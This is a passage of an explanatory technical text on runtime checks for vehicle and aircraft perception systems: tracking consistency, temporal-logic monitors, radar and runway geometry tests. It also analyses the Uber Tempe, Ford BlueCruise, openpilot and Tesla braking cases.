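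Aircraft designers use a longer confirmation time where a wrong response would be more dangerous. On the A330, the protection that supplied 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator acted at once at cruising height. Below 500 feet, where a false pitch-down would have been far more dangerous, it acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for 2 seconds. Since step 2 rejects any unit that is wrong for more than a second, one faulty unit could not trigger the protection near the ground. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 60 metres in 2 seconds, almost its whole stopping distance.

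### Limits on acceleration, size and ground contact

Checking an output against a physical limit requires no history of the object or statistics about the detector. For instance, tyre grip limits a car's braking and cornering to roughly 10 metres per second squared on a dry road, so a track that exceeds this limit contains an error.

Applying such a limit is difficult because most modules report speed, so the monitor must calculate acceleration from the difference between two frames. If each reported speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.71. Dividing by the 0.1 seconds between frames gives an acceleration error of 7.1 metres per second squared, so a car at constant speed would appear to break the limit in about one frame in six. Comparing speeds half a second apart reduces the error to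 1.4 metres per second squared, which makes the check usable, but a sudden jump then stands out less and takes longer to confirm.

Size limits depend on the class. A pedestrian 4 metres tall or a car 1 metre long is wrong in its size or its class. With a camera, size and distance also constrain each other:

height in the image (pixels) = focal length (pixels) × real height ÷ distance

The pedestrian in the first section's object list is 1.7 metres tall and 24 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the box around her should be 71 pixels tall. If the module gave her distance as 40 metres with the same box, she would have to be 2.8 metres tall.

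The point where an object touches the ground gives a second estimate of its distance. On a flat road, if a camera is 1.5 metres above the surface and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of someone 24 metres away appear 62.5 pixels below the horizon, since 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 24 = 62.5. If the lower edge of a box is well above that line, the object is either off the ground or further away. Real roads are not flat, and cars pitch when they brake. A pitch error of 1 degree moves the horizon by 17 pixels and can change the estimate from 24 to 33 metres, so a monitor has to either measure the pitch or allow a wide margin.

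These checks use the network's own box, so they are only partly independent of the network. They can catch a reported distance that does not fit the box, but they cannot detect that the box surrounds a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus if the picture is life-sized and low enough.

### Rules in temporal logic and assertions

Engineers need a way to write such conditions down so that a program can check them on every frame. Temporal logic is one. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "in the previous frame", "always during the last second" and "since". Older versions of it describe a fixed set of signals, such as a speed and a temperature, and do not suit an object list, whose length changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, use a version that can also refer to every object in a frame, to its class and confidence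 score, and to the area of its box. Two of their rules are:

- Every object with a confidence score above 0.8 that is not near the edge of the image must also have been in the previous frame, with a score above 0.7.
- The box of every object must overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent.

The first rule makes an exception for objects that appear at the edge of the image, but not for a child who steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image. In that case the rule will raise an alarm at a correct detection. An alarm can also mean that the detector missed the object in the previous frame, or that the current detection is false. The rule does not distinguish these cases, so deleting the object at every alarm would be dangerous.

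Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. Checking a rule took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule refers to at once, though not for these two simple rules. The tests measured only speed, not how many perception errors the rules catch.

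Both rules depend on matching objects in the current frame to those in the previous one. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which presents a more expressive logic of the same family, assumes that a tracker gives each object one identity for the whole recording. If the tracker changes a pedestrian's identity, the first rule treats her as a new object, even though the detector has detected her throughout.

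Temporal logic can also describe the traffic situation instead of the object list. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates from camera images how far a safety rule is from being broken. For the rule "the gap stayed above 10 metres during the last two seconds", that margin is the smallest gap in those two seconds minus 10 metres. The method uses recordings with known answers to measure how wrong the network's estimates tend to be, then subtracts an allowance for that error. This gives a lower bound on the true margin that holds with a chosen probability. In tests on recorded drives from the robotaxi company Waymo, the bound held as often as that probability required.

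That bound assumes that new drives resemble the ones used to set the allowance. The monitor is also a learned model, so an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in both the monitor and the detector it is meant to back up.

Assertions are a less formal alternative. An assertion is a condition in the code that the program tests as it runs. Typical assertions for a detector are that an object does not vanish for a frame or two and then return, that two cars do not occupy the same space, and that a parked car does not become a pedestrian. An assertion can be any short function, so it is easier to write than a logical formula but harder to analyse for gaps. Developers also run assertions over recorded drives to find frames worth labelling for the next round of training, where a false alarm wastes only a person's time.

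### Comparing a predicted vehicle with its radar echo

The checks so far use only the module's outputs and general knowledge of the world. A stronger test compares the raw measurement with what the sensor should have recorded if the output were true. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) presents such a test for the moments before a crash. An object can then appear so suddenly that a tracker has no time to build up a history, so each frame has to be checked on its own.

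The detector is a network that turns one radar measurement into a box with a position, size and heading (the direction the vehicle points). A physical model then calculates the expected echo from the box in four steps. First, it works out which sides of the vehicle face the radar. It then divides the edges of the box into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres and estimates how strongly each one reflects, given its distance and angle. Next, it adds extra reflections at the wheels, where different parts of a rolling tyre move at between zero and twice the speed of the car. Finally, it estimates how many radar points each cell should produce.

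The test compares the positions, number and strength of the points in the expected and measured echoes. It measures the differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The program repeats the comparison with the box turned by each whole degree from −10 to +10 and keeps the heading with the smallest total distance.

| Heading error over 1,192 test frames | Network alone | With the physical check |
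|---|---|---|
| Typical size (root mean square) | 5.28° | 4.29° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error exceeded in 5% of frames | 11.16° | 9.37° |

A heading error of 5 degrees is worth correcting, because a car moving at 15 metres per second will be 1.3 metres to the side of its predicted position after one second.

The physical model is not very precise, though. Given boxes with the correct heading, it still turned them by 3.35 degrees on average, more than the network's median error of 2.24 degrees. It helps mainly where the network is badly wrong, and it may worsen some headings that were nearly right. All the recordings show one test car, indoors, in front of a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres, and the researchers tuned the model to that radar.

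The method also corrects boxes rather than rejecting them. In each frame, the program rescales the three distances so that the best of the 21 headings scores 0 and the worst scores 1. These scores show which heading fits best but not whether it fits well, so even a box containing only stray reflections would get a best heading. Rejecting false objects would require a limit on the distances before rescaling, which the experiment did not test.

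### Checking image points against the shape of a runway

When an aircraft approaches a runway, a single image contains enough geometry for a check because the runway's real dimensions are known. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the runway's four corners in the image and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver then estimates the aircraft position and orientation from which the real corners would appear closest to the detected points. The remaining differences, called residuals, are combined in the same kind of sum as d² in a tracker's gate. Satellite navigation receivers use the same method to find a faulty satellite.

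Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers to describe. That leaves two degrees of freedom for checking, so the residuals follow the same chi-square distribution as in the tracking example, and the 99 per cent limit is again 9.21.

The researchers had seen their network place the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position makes a runway of the known length look like that, so the residuals become large. To test the check, they shifted the far end by the same distance in the predictions for all 1,261 validation images. The residual sums for the altered predictions were clearly separate from those for the unaltered ones. The test covered only this one kind of gross error, which was artificially introduced.

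The limit's accuracy depends on the stated standard deviations. The network's were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging them by about 20 per cent. Without that correction, the sum would be 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the share of good images that fail a 99 per cent limit would rise from 1 to about 4 per cent. Standard deviations that are too large reject fewer good images but let more bad points through.

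### Errors that are smooth and physically possible

Suppose the detector's position for the car ahead starts drifting left at 1 metre per second while the real car stays in its lane. At ten frames a second, with the simple tracker from the first section (a = 0.5, b = 0.1), each new detection is only slightly to the left of the prediction. The tracker soon includes the drift in its estimate of the car's sideways speed and starts to predict it. The innovation never exceeds 0.15 metres, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, d² stays below 0.1, about a hundredth of the limit.

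The other checks pass too. The apparent sideways acceleration peaks at 1.5 metres per second squared, the size does not change, the wheels stay on the road, and each box overlaps the previous one by 94 per cent. After two seconds the car ahead, which is 1.8 metres wide, appears 2 metres to the left of its true position, and the planner treats the path as clear. Tighter limits would not solve the problem, because a real lane change looks much the same. Sudden errors are easier to catch, since a jump of 2 metres in one frame would have given d² = 16 and failed at once.

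The runway check has the same weakness. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated, the solver can find a position that fits the wrong points exactly, leaving residuals of zero. For example, if two thermometers both read 5 degrees too high, their average is 5 degrees too high and they agree perfectly. If only one is wrong, the average is off by 2.5 degrees, but the readings differ by 5. A consistency check can detect only the part of an error that leaves the measurements in disagreement with the estimate. Airbus knew of a similar case on the A330, in which two units wrong by a similar amount would lead the computers to reject the correct third one, and calculated its probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour.

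If a check cannot find such errors, engineers can at least calculate how large they might be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, do this for the runway system. A protection level is an upper bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if a fault has slipped through the check. If it exceeds the largest error that the landing can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft uses other instruments. For each direction, the bound has two parts:

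protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first part covers a hidden fault. The program looks for the fault with the largest ratio of the change it causes in the position to the residual it leaves. That ratio is g, and λ is the largest residual that could still plausibly pass the check. The second part covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated position and k depends on the accepted risk.

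In a simulated approach using the runway's four corners, the bound along the direction of flight was more than 400 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre. When the aircraft is lined up with the runway, moving closer changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the nose, so an error in locating a corner can easily be mistaken for a difference in distance. Using 20 points along the runway instead of four reduced the bound to about 32 metres. Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument reduced the bound at 2 kilometres from over 700 metres to under 140.

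These figures depend on an assumption about how the network fails. Without any restriction on faults, the bound would be infinite. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point goes wrong independently, with a probability of one in 10,000. With four corners, the method can cover only one wrong corner at a time. But haze or an unfamiliar runway marking could mislead the network about several points at once. Fault rates for satellite navigation are based on years of monitoring records, but no comparable record exists for the points a network finds in an image.

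## The 2018 Tempe crash: losing an object's history when its class changes

The checks in the previous section need a record of an object's earlier positions to compare with its latest one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Each time the car's software changed its classification of her, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions.

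The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The system used lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

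### What the car logged

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second in the right-hand of two through lanes. The woman was walking across the road from the central reservation on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. The system could class an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

| Time before impact | Distance to impact point | Class | Predicted path |
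|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 99 m | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 50 m | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
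| 2.5 s | 47 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the others follow approximately from the logged speeds.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software reset its prediction to "stationary" each time the object's class changed. If the class then stayed the same for another reading, the software predicted that the object would move along the lane with the traffic. Neither prediction included any movement across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, but by 1.2 seconds she had walked too far for that to work.

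Her actual movement was easy to extrapolate. At the first detection she was about 3 metres from the central reservation, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane, roughly 3 metres further on, which gives a speed of about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would have crossed the 4.1-metre lane in 2.3 seconds and entered the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The log shows her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The simple constant-velocity tracker from the first section would therefore have predicted the conflict while the car was still 74 metres away.

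The radar could not supply this speed by itself, because it measures only motion towards or away from the sensor. When it first detected her, she was about 9 metres to the side of the car's path and 107 metres ahead, so her walking brought her closer to the radar by only about 0.15 metres per second. Some newer lidars, which measure the speed of every point in a single sweep, have the same limitation. In *AevaScenes*, Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a lidar manufacturer, found that adding these speeds raised one detector's accuracy for moving cars more than 200 metres away from 33 to 67 out of 100. But the points in the middle of a bus driving across the sensor's view showed a speed of zero. Such a system still has to compare positions over time to measure how fast something is crossing the road.

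### The rules for predicting a path

The software predicted an object's path from two things: its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of following that lane. Three rules then determined what happened in Tempe:

- **History depended on class.** After a change of class, the software no longer used the object's earlier positions to predict its path.
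- **Objects classed as "other" had no goal.** The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- **Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing.** The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept classing her as a pedestrian.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would follow the lane, and when it classified her as "other", it predicted that she would stay still. Her earlier positions would have contradicted both predictions, but the software dropped them from the calculation each time her class changed.

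The crosswalk rule is harder to assess. By the NTSB's account, the software could have predicted her crossing from her velocity if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. But the investigators also say that it never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and they do not explain how her location affected the classifier. Such a crossing was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

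### How much time there was to brake

The system limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Full braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. From 20 metres per second, a stop within these limits works out as follows:

- distance while braking builds up = 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.7 m
- speed at the end of that phase = 20 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 = 15.1 m/s
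- distance at full braking = 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 m

The total is 42 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, so it had 32 metres to spare, which it covered in 1.6 seconds. It could therefore have stopped without braking harder than its own rules allowed if it had begun braking by about 2.3 seconds before impact. The lidar had been detecting her since 5.2 seconds before impact, so the software had 2.9 seconds to establish that she was crossing. Even the slowest confirmation rule in the previous section needs less than one second.

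### The one-second wait

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with 22 metres left. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than its limits allowed. It then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The system did not warn the operator when this second began.

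Uber told the investigators that it added the wait because false alarms could have made the car swerve or brake violently. The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard where a human would not is likely to cause rear-end collisions, as Ladkin (2019) points out in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

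After the wait, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the speed of impact. Waiting and then limiting the braking made little sense for a real obstacle. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and the car moved 19 metres closer during the one-second wait, so the permitted braking could then be enough only if the obstacle had moved. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour (17.4 metres per second).

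Removing the wait would not have helped much on its own. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact with the same limit on jerk, it would have hit her at about 15.5 metres per second, because the brakes would not yet have reached full force. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 10 metres per second. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes.

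### The operator and the disabled Volvo system

The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

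Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a second channel, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision, usually because the car slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

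### Uber's repairs and the rerun

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after changing all of these rules. The software now used all of an object's earlier positions, even after its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. It no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked to reduce the severity of crashes it could not prevent. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

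Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document of the investigation, Uber reported that this version classed the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross. Uber also reported that it would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact, well ahead of the deadline of 2.3 seconds.

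The rerun does not show whether keeping the history was enough. The new software classed her correctly, so the rerun did not test an object whose class keeps switching, and the software also contained other changes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but this evidence is limited because the company was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. At that speed a stop within the new limits takes about 11 metres, compared with 32 metres at the speed of the Tempe car. Faster cars must act on objects further away, where detections are less reliable.

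### Tracking without relying on class

A tracker can work independently of classification. It matches detections by position and motion, using a gate, and stores the class as a property that can change without affecting the rest of the track. The planner can then apply a rule that the car must react to anything on a collision course, whatever its class. Ladkin says Uber's design ruled out such a rule.

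Many trackers still depend on class. *Easy-Poly* (2025), a tracker for driving, matches detections to tracks separately for each class. In a tracker that relies entirely on such matching, an object reclassified from pedestrian to bicycle can't join its old track, so the tracker has to start a new one and the object's history is lost, much as happened in Tempe.

In *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild*, Li, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this restriction on camera video. Their association score, out of 100, shows how well a tracker links each object's detections over time.

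| Use of class in matching | Driving video (8 classes) | General video (hundreds of classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Match only within the same class | 48.9 | 27.4 |
| Ignore class | 52.0 | 33.5 |
| Use similarity between classes to narrow the candidates | 52.9 | 35.0 |

Trackers that ignored class worked better than trackers that trusted it, especially where there were many classes to confuse. But these trackers compared how objects looked in images, and lidar points carry much less information about appearance. A lidar tracker that ignores class may be more likely to confuse a pedestrian with a post beside her.

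Li and colleagues also give each track the class that the detector reports most often, as does *NextStop* (2025), a lidar tracker. This keeps the class stable but cannot produce a class that the detector never reports. In Tempe, the most frequent class would have been "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". A planner that treated "other" as stationary would still have made the wrong prediction, so a planner also needs to use the measured velocity of objects it cannot identify.

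An object's class does help predict its motion, since a pedestrian can turn abruptly while a car has to follow a curve. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) compared a tracker that used the same uncertainty settings for all objects with versions that had separate settings for each class. The separate settings raised the overall tracking score only from 73.3 to between 73.5 and 73.8, and reduced the number of times the tracker confused one object with another from 226 to between 190 and 208. The researchers tuned and tested the settings on the same recordings, which favours the versions with more settings. All versions also used class in the first stage of matching, so the experiment does not show how much worse tracking would be if it ignored class completely.

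Keeping an object's history also cannot make up for poor detections. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied objects from classes the detector had not been trained on. The predicted class and confidence score of such objects often change from frame to frame. They trained a small language model to decide whether a detection belongs to a track, and hid the names of the unfamiliar classes so that it had to rely on position and shape. The overall tracking score for unfamiliar classes rose from 2.2 with an earlier method to 22.4, but this was still less than half the score for familiar classes, which fell from 52.3 to 48.9.

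Other researchers have removed the fixed list of classes from detection as well. The system in *Zero-Shot 4D Lidar Panoptic Segmentation* (2025) separates and follows objects of any class in lidar data. A car with such a system would also track drifting snow and plastic bags, and it would need a way to avoid braking for them. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a reply to Ladkin's post, Driscoll (2019) argues that for now a car only needs to distinguish objects that are dangerous to hit from objects that are not. Even that distinction requires a classifier, and Driscoll doubts that automated systems will be able to classify snow.

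## Filters that discard true detections

Perception software drops detections that look unreliable or harmless so that the vehicle doesn't brake for things like plastic bags and road signs. The filter may be a minimum confidence score, a rule about which kinds of object matter, or a gate like the one in a tracker. Each will sometimes drop a real obstacle.

### What needless braking costs

The risk of a rear-end collision from needless braking depends partly on how much speed the car loses. Suppose the driver behind copies the braking exactly, but only after a reaction time. The gap between the two cars then shrinks by

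lost gap = speed lost × reaction time

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, a car that slows from 30 to 21 metres per second shortens the gap between them by 13.5 metres. A car that brakes to a complete stop shortens it by 45 metres, so a driver who was 30 metres behind must brake harder or hit it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that came to a complete stop on freeways, reportedly with the company's driver-assistance system in use. False detections may not have caused those stops, but a false detection that stopped a car would create the same danger.

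False alarms also annoy drivers, who may then switch the system off and lose its protection against real obstacles.

### The threshold for braking

Let p be the probability that a detection is a real obstacle in the car's path. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle, both in the same unit, such as expected injuries. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

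- braking: (1 − p) × C_false
- not braking: p × C_miss

Braking is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false braking, the car should brake whenever the probability that the obstacle is real is above 1 per cent. It would then brake needlessly up to 99 times for each real obstacle, but this would still do less harm overall than ignoring those detections.

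Even a threshold of 1 per cent can discard real obstacles, because they are rare among the candidates. Suppose that one in 10,000 stationary radar echoes ahead comes from a stopped vehicle in the car's lane, and that a classifier flags 99 per cent of those vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among a million echoes, it flags 99 of the 100 stopped vehicles and 9,999 of the 999,900 other things. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged echoes, or 0.98 per cent, come from stopped vehicles, so a car that follows the rule does not brake.

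A second sensor changes the result. Suppose a camera confirms 90 per cent of the real vehicles and 5 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the radar's.

| Evidence | Probability of a stopped vehicle | Brake at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary echo alone | 0.01% | No |
| Radar classifier flags it | 0.98% | No, by a small margin |
| Radar flags it, camera confirms | 15% | Yes |
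| Radar flags it, camera does not confirm | 0.10% | No |

The last row means that the filter discards a true detection whenever the camera misses the vehicle, which happens for about one stopped vehicle in ten with these numbers. The calculation also requires p to be a real probability, and a detector's confidence score often isn't.

The right threshold also depends on how attentive the driver is. If an attentive driver would avoid 99 of every 100 stopped vehicles without help, the system's failure to brake causes harm in only one case in 100. C_miss then falls from 99 times C_false to 0.99 times, and the threshold rises from 1 to 50 per cent. For a driver who is looking at a phone, the right threshold is still 1 per cent, so software set for an attentive driver will fail to brake for some obstacles when it should.

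### Why cruise control ignores stationary objects

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. Many versions rely on radar, which measures distance and closing speed well but direction only coarsely. Subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed gives the object's speed along the road. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, an object closing at 10 is moving ahead at 20 and is almost certainly a vehicle. An object closing at 30 is stationary, and could be a stopped car but is far more often a sign, a bridge, a guard rail or a drain cover.

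Direction would help to tell these apart, but not at long range. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared. Suppose its radar cannot separate echoes less than 4 degrees apart. At 150 metres, 4 degrees covers 10.5 metres, almost three lanes, and a bridge 5 metres above the radar is only 1.9 degrees higher than a car on the road beneath it. With hard braking the car needs only 64 metres to stop, and at that distance the bridge is 4.5 degrees higher, enough for the radar to separate the two. Emergency braking can therefore wait for better evidence than cruise control can.

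Designers have often made cruise control ignore stationary objects at high speed. This removes nearly all the false alarms from bridges and signs, but it also discards every detection of a car that has broken down in the lane.

### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio at 74.7 mph (33 metres per second) and one in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph (32 metres per second). Three people in or near the stationary vehicles died. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

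NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes three functions that could have responded:

| Function | Action | Response to a stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Slows the car gently | None at motorway speeds, by design |
| Forward collision warning | Alerts the driver | Possible at any speed above 3 mph |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes if the driver does not | Possible at any speed above 3 mph, but only with high confidence from camera and radar together |

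According to the NTSB, the cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and also examined the crashes, says this happens at 62 mph and above in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. The hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so at the top of its speed range the cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles. The owner's manual does not mention this.

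"Stationary" here means that the car's sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so a car that brakes to a halt in view still counts as traffic. In both crashes, another car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicle, so the Ford's sensors may not have had a clear view of it until late.

Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and because needless sudden braking affects surrounding traffic. It also said it did not expect the current generation of emergency braking based on camera and radar to have enough confidence to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. That left the driver as the only protection, and neither driver was paying attention. The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance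 on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol.

The Philadelphia car's radar and camera together registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the system had too little confidence that it was a threat to request emergency braking. The camera on its own detected no threat, and the investigators think the detection probably came from the radar. This matches the last row of the table above.

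Acting on that detection would have changed little, because the car was travelling at 72.4 mph and was 13 metres from the stopped car. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to reach a deceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, the car would have lost about 7 mph before impact. The more serious failure was that neither sensor had detected the stopped car earlier, though the cruise control would not have responded even if one had.

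In San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise data did not record the crash, so nobody can tell whether the system detected the stationary car and discarded it. The NTSB still listed the system's inability to detect and respond to that car as a contributing factor. According to a news report on ArcaMax, Ford maintains that the functioning of its emergency braking and speed-limit-aware cruise control was not found to be a factor in either crash.

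NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 and expanded it in January 2025 into an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. The agency found four more collisions in which Fords hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. Two involved a Mach-E with BlueCruise, and two involved models with a simpler Ford system that uses the same kind of cruise control. NHTSA also collected 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Among these it noticed a trend of drivers expecting the cruise control to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, then having to brake hard themselves. In some cases the emergency system braked for them, so it sometimes backs up the cruise control.

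### The openpilot inquiry

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai driver-assistance devices. Owners fix the device to the windscreen and connect it to the car's controls. Its open-source software, openpilot, then steers the car and on many models controls its speed. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency listed five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and another 11 were injured in four of the five. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles."

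In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. The device was running FrogPilot, a third-party modified version of openpilot, according to *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. According to the same report, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect the performance of openpilot's cruise control, and that the software limits how hard it brakes.

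The evidence does not yet show whether detections were missed or discarded. The newest comma.ai device relies on cameras alone, so a radar rule like Ford's cannot be part of it. On some car models, however, openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking, as the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out. If that cruise control ignores stationary objects at high speed, the car will not slow for them, even if openpilot's cameras detect them. A device may also have been switched on without controlling the car. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but has not determined the cause.

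### Tesla's unexpected braking

Tesla had the opposite problem. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked on motorways for no visible reason. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), cites 354 complaints and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. NHTSA later raised its estimate to 695,000.

NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the closure on 2 July. Typically a car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents, roughly one for every 27 cars, but no collisions or injuries. By the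 formula above, losing 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) shortens the gap to the car behind by about 13 metres if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and most following drivers have that much to spare.

Some of the pattern in the data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A radar can contradict a camera that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, because a shadow returns no echo. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates to reduce unexpected braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity explains part of the change in complaints, because they had risen around the time of the inquiry's opening, a recall and news coverage.

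The closing document does not address how the updates affected the detection of real obstacles. If Tesla removed the false detections by improving the network, true detections need not have declined. If it raised a threshold, the cars would also ignore some real vehicles. The complaint figures would look equally good in both cases, so distinguishing them would require Tesla's data on how often the cars failed to slow for real vehicles before and after the updates. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists.

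### A pole that the software rated as harmless
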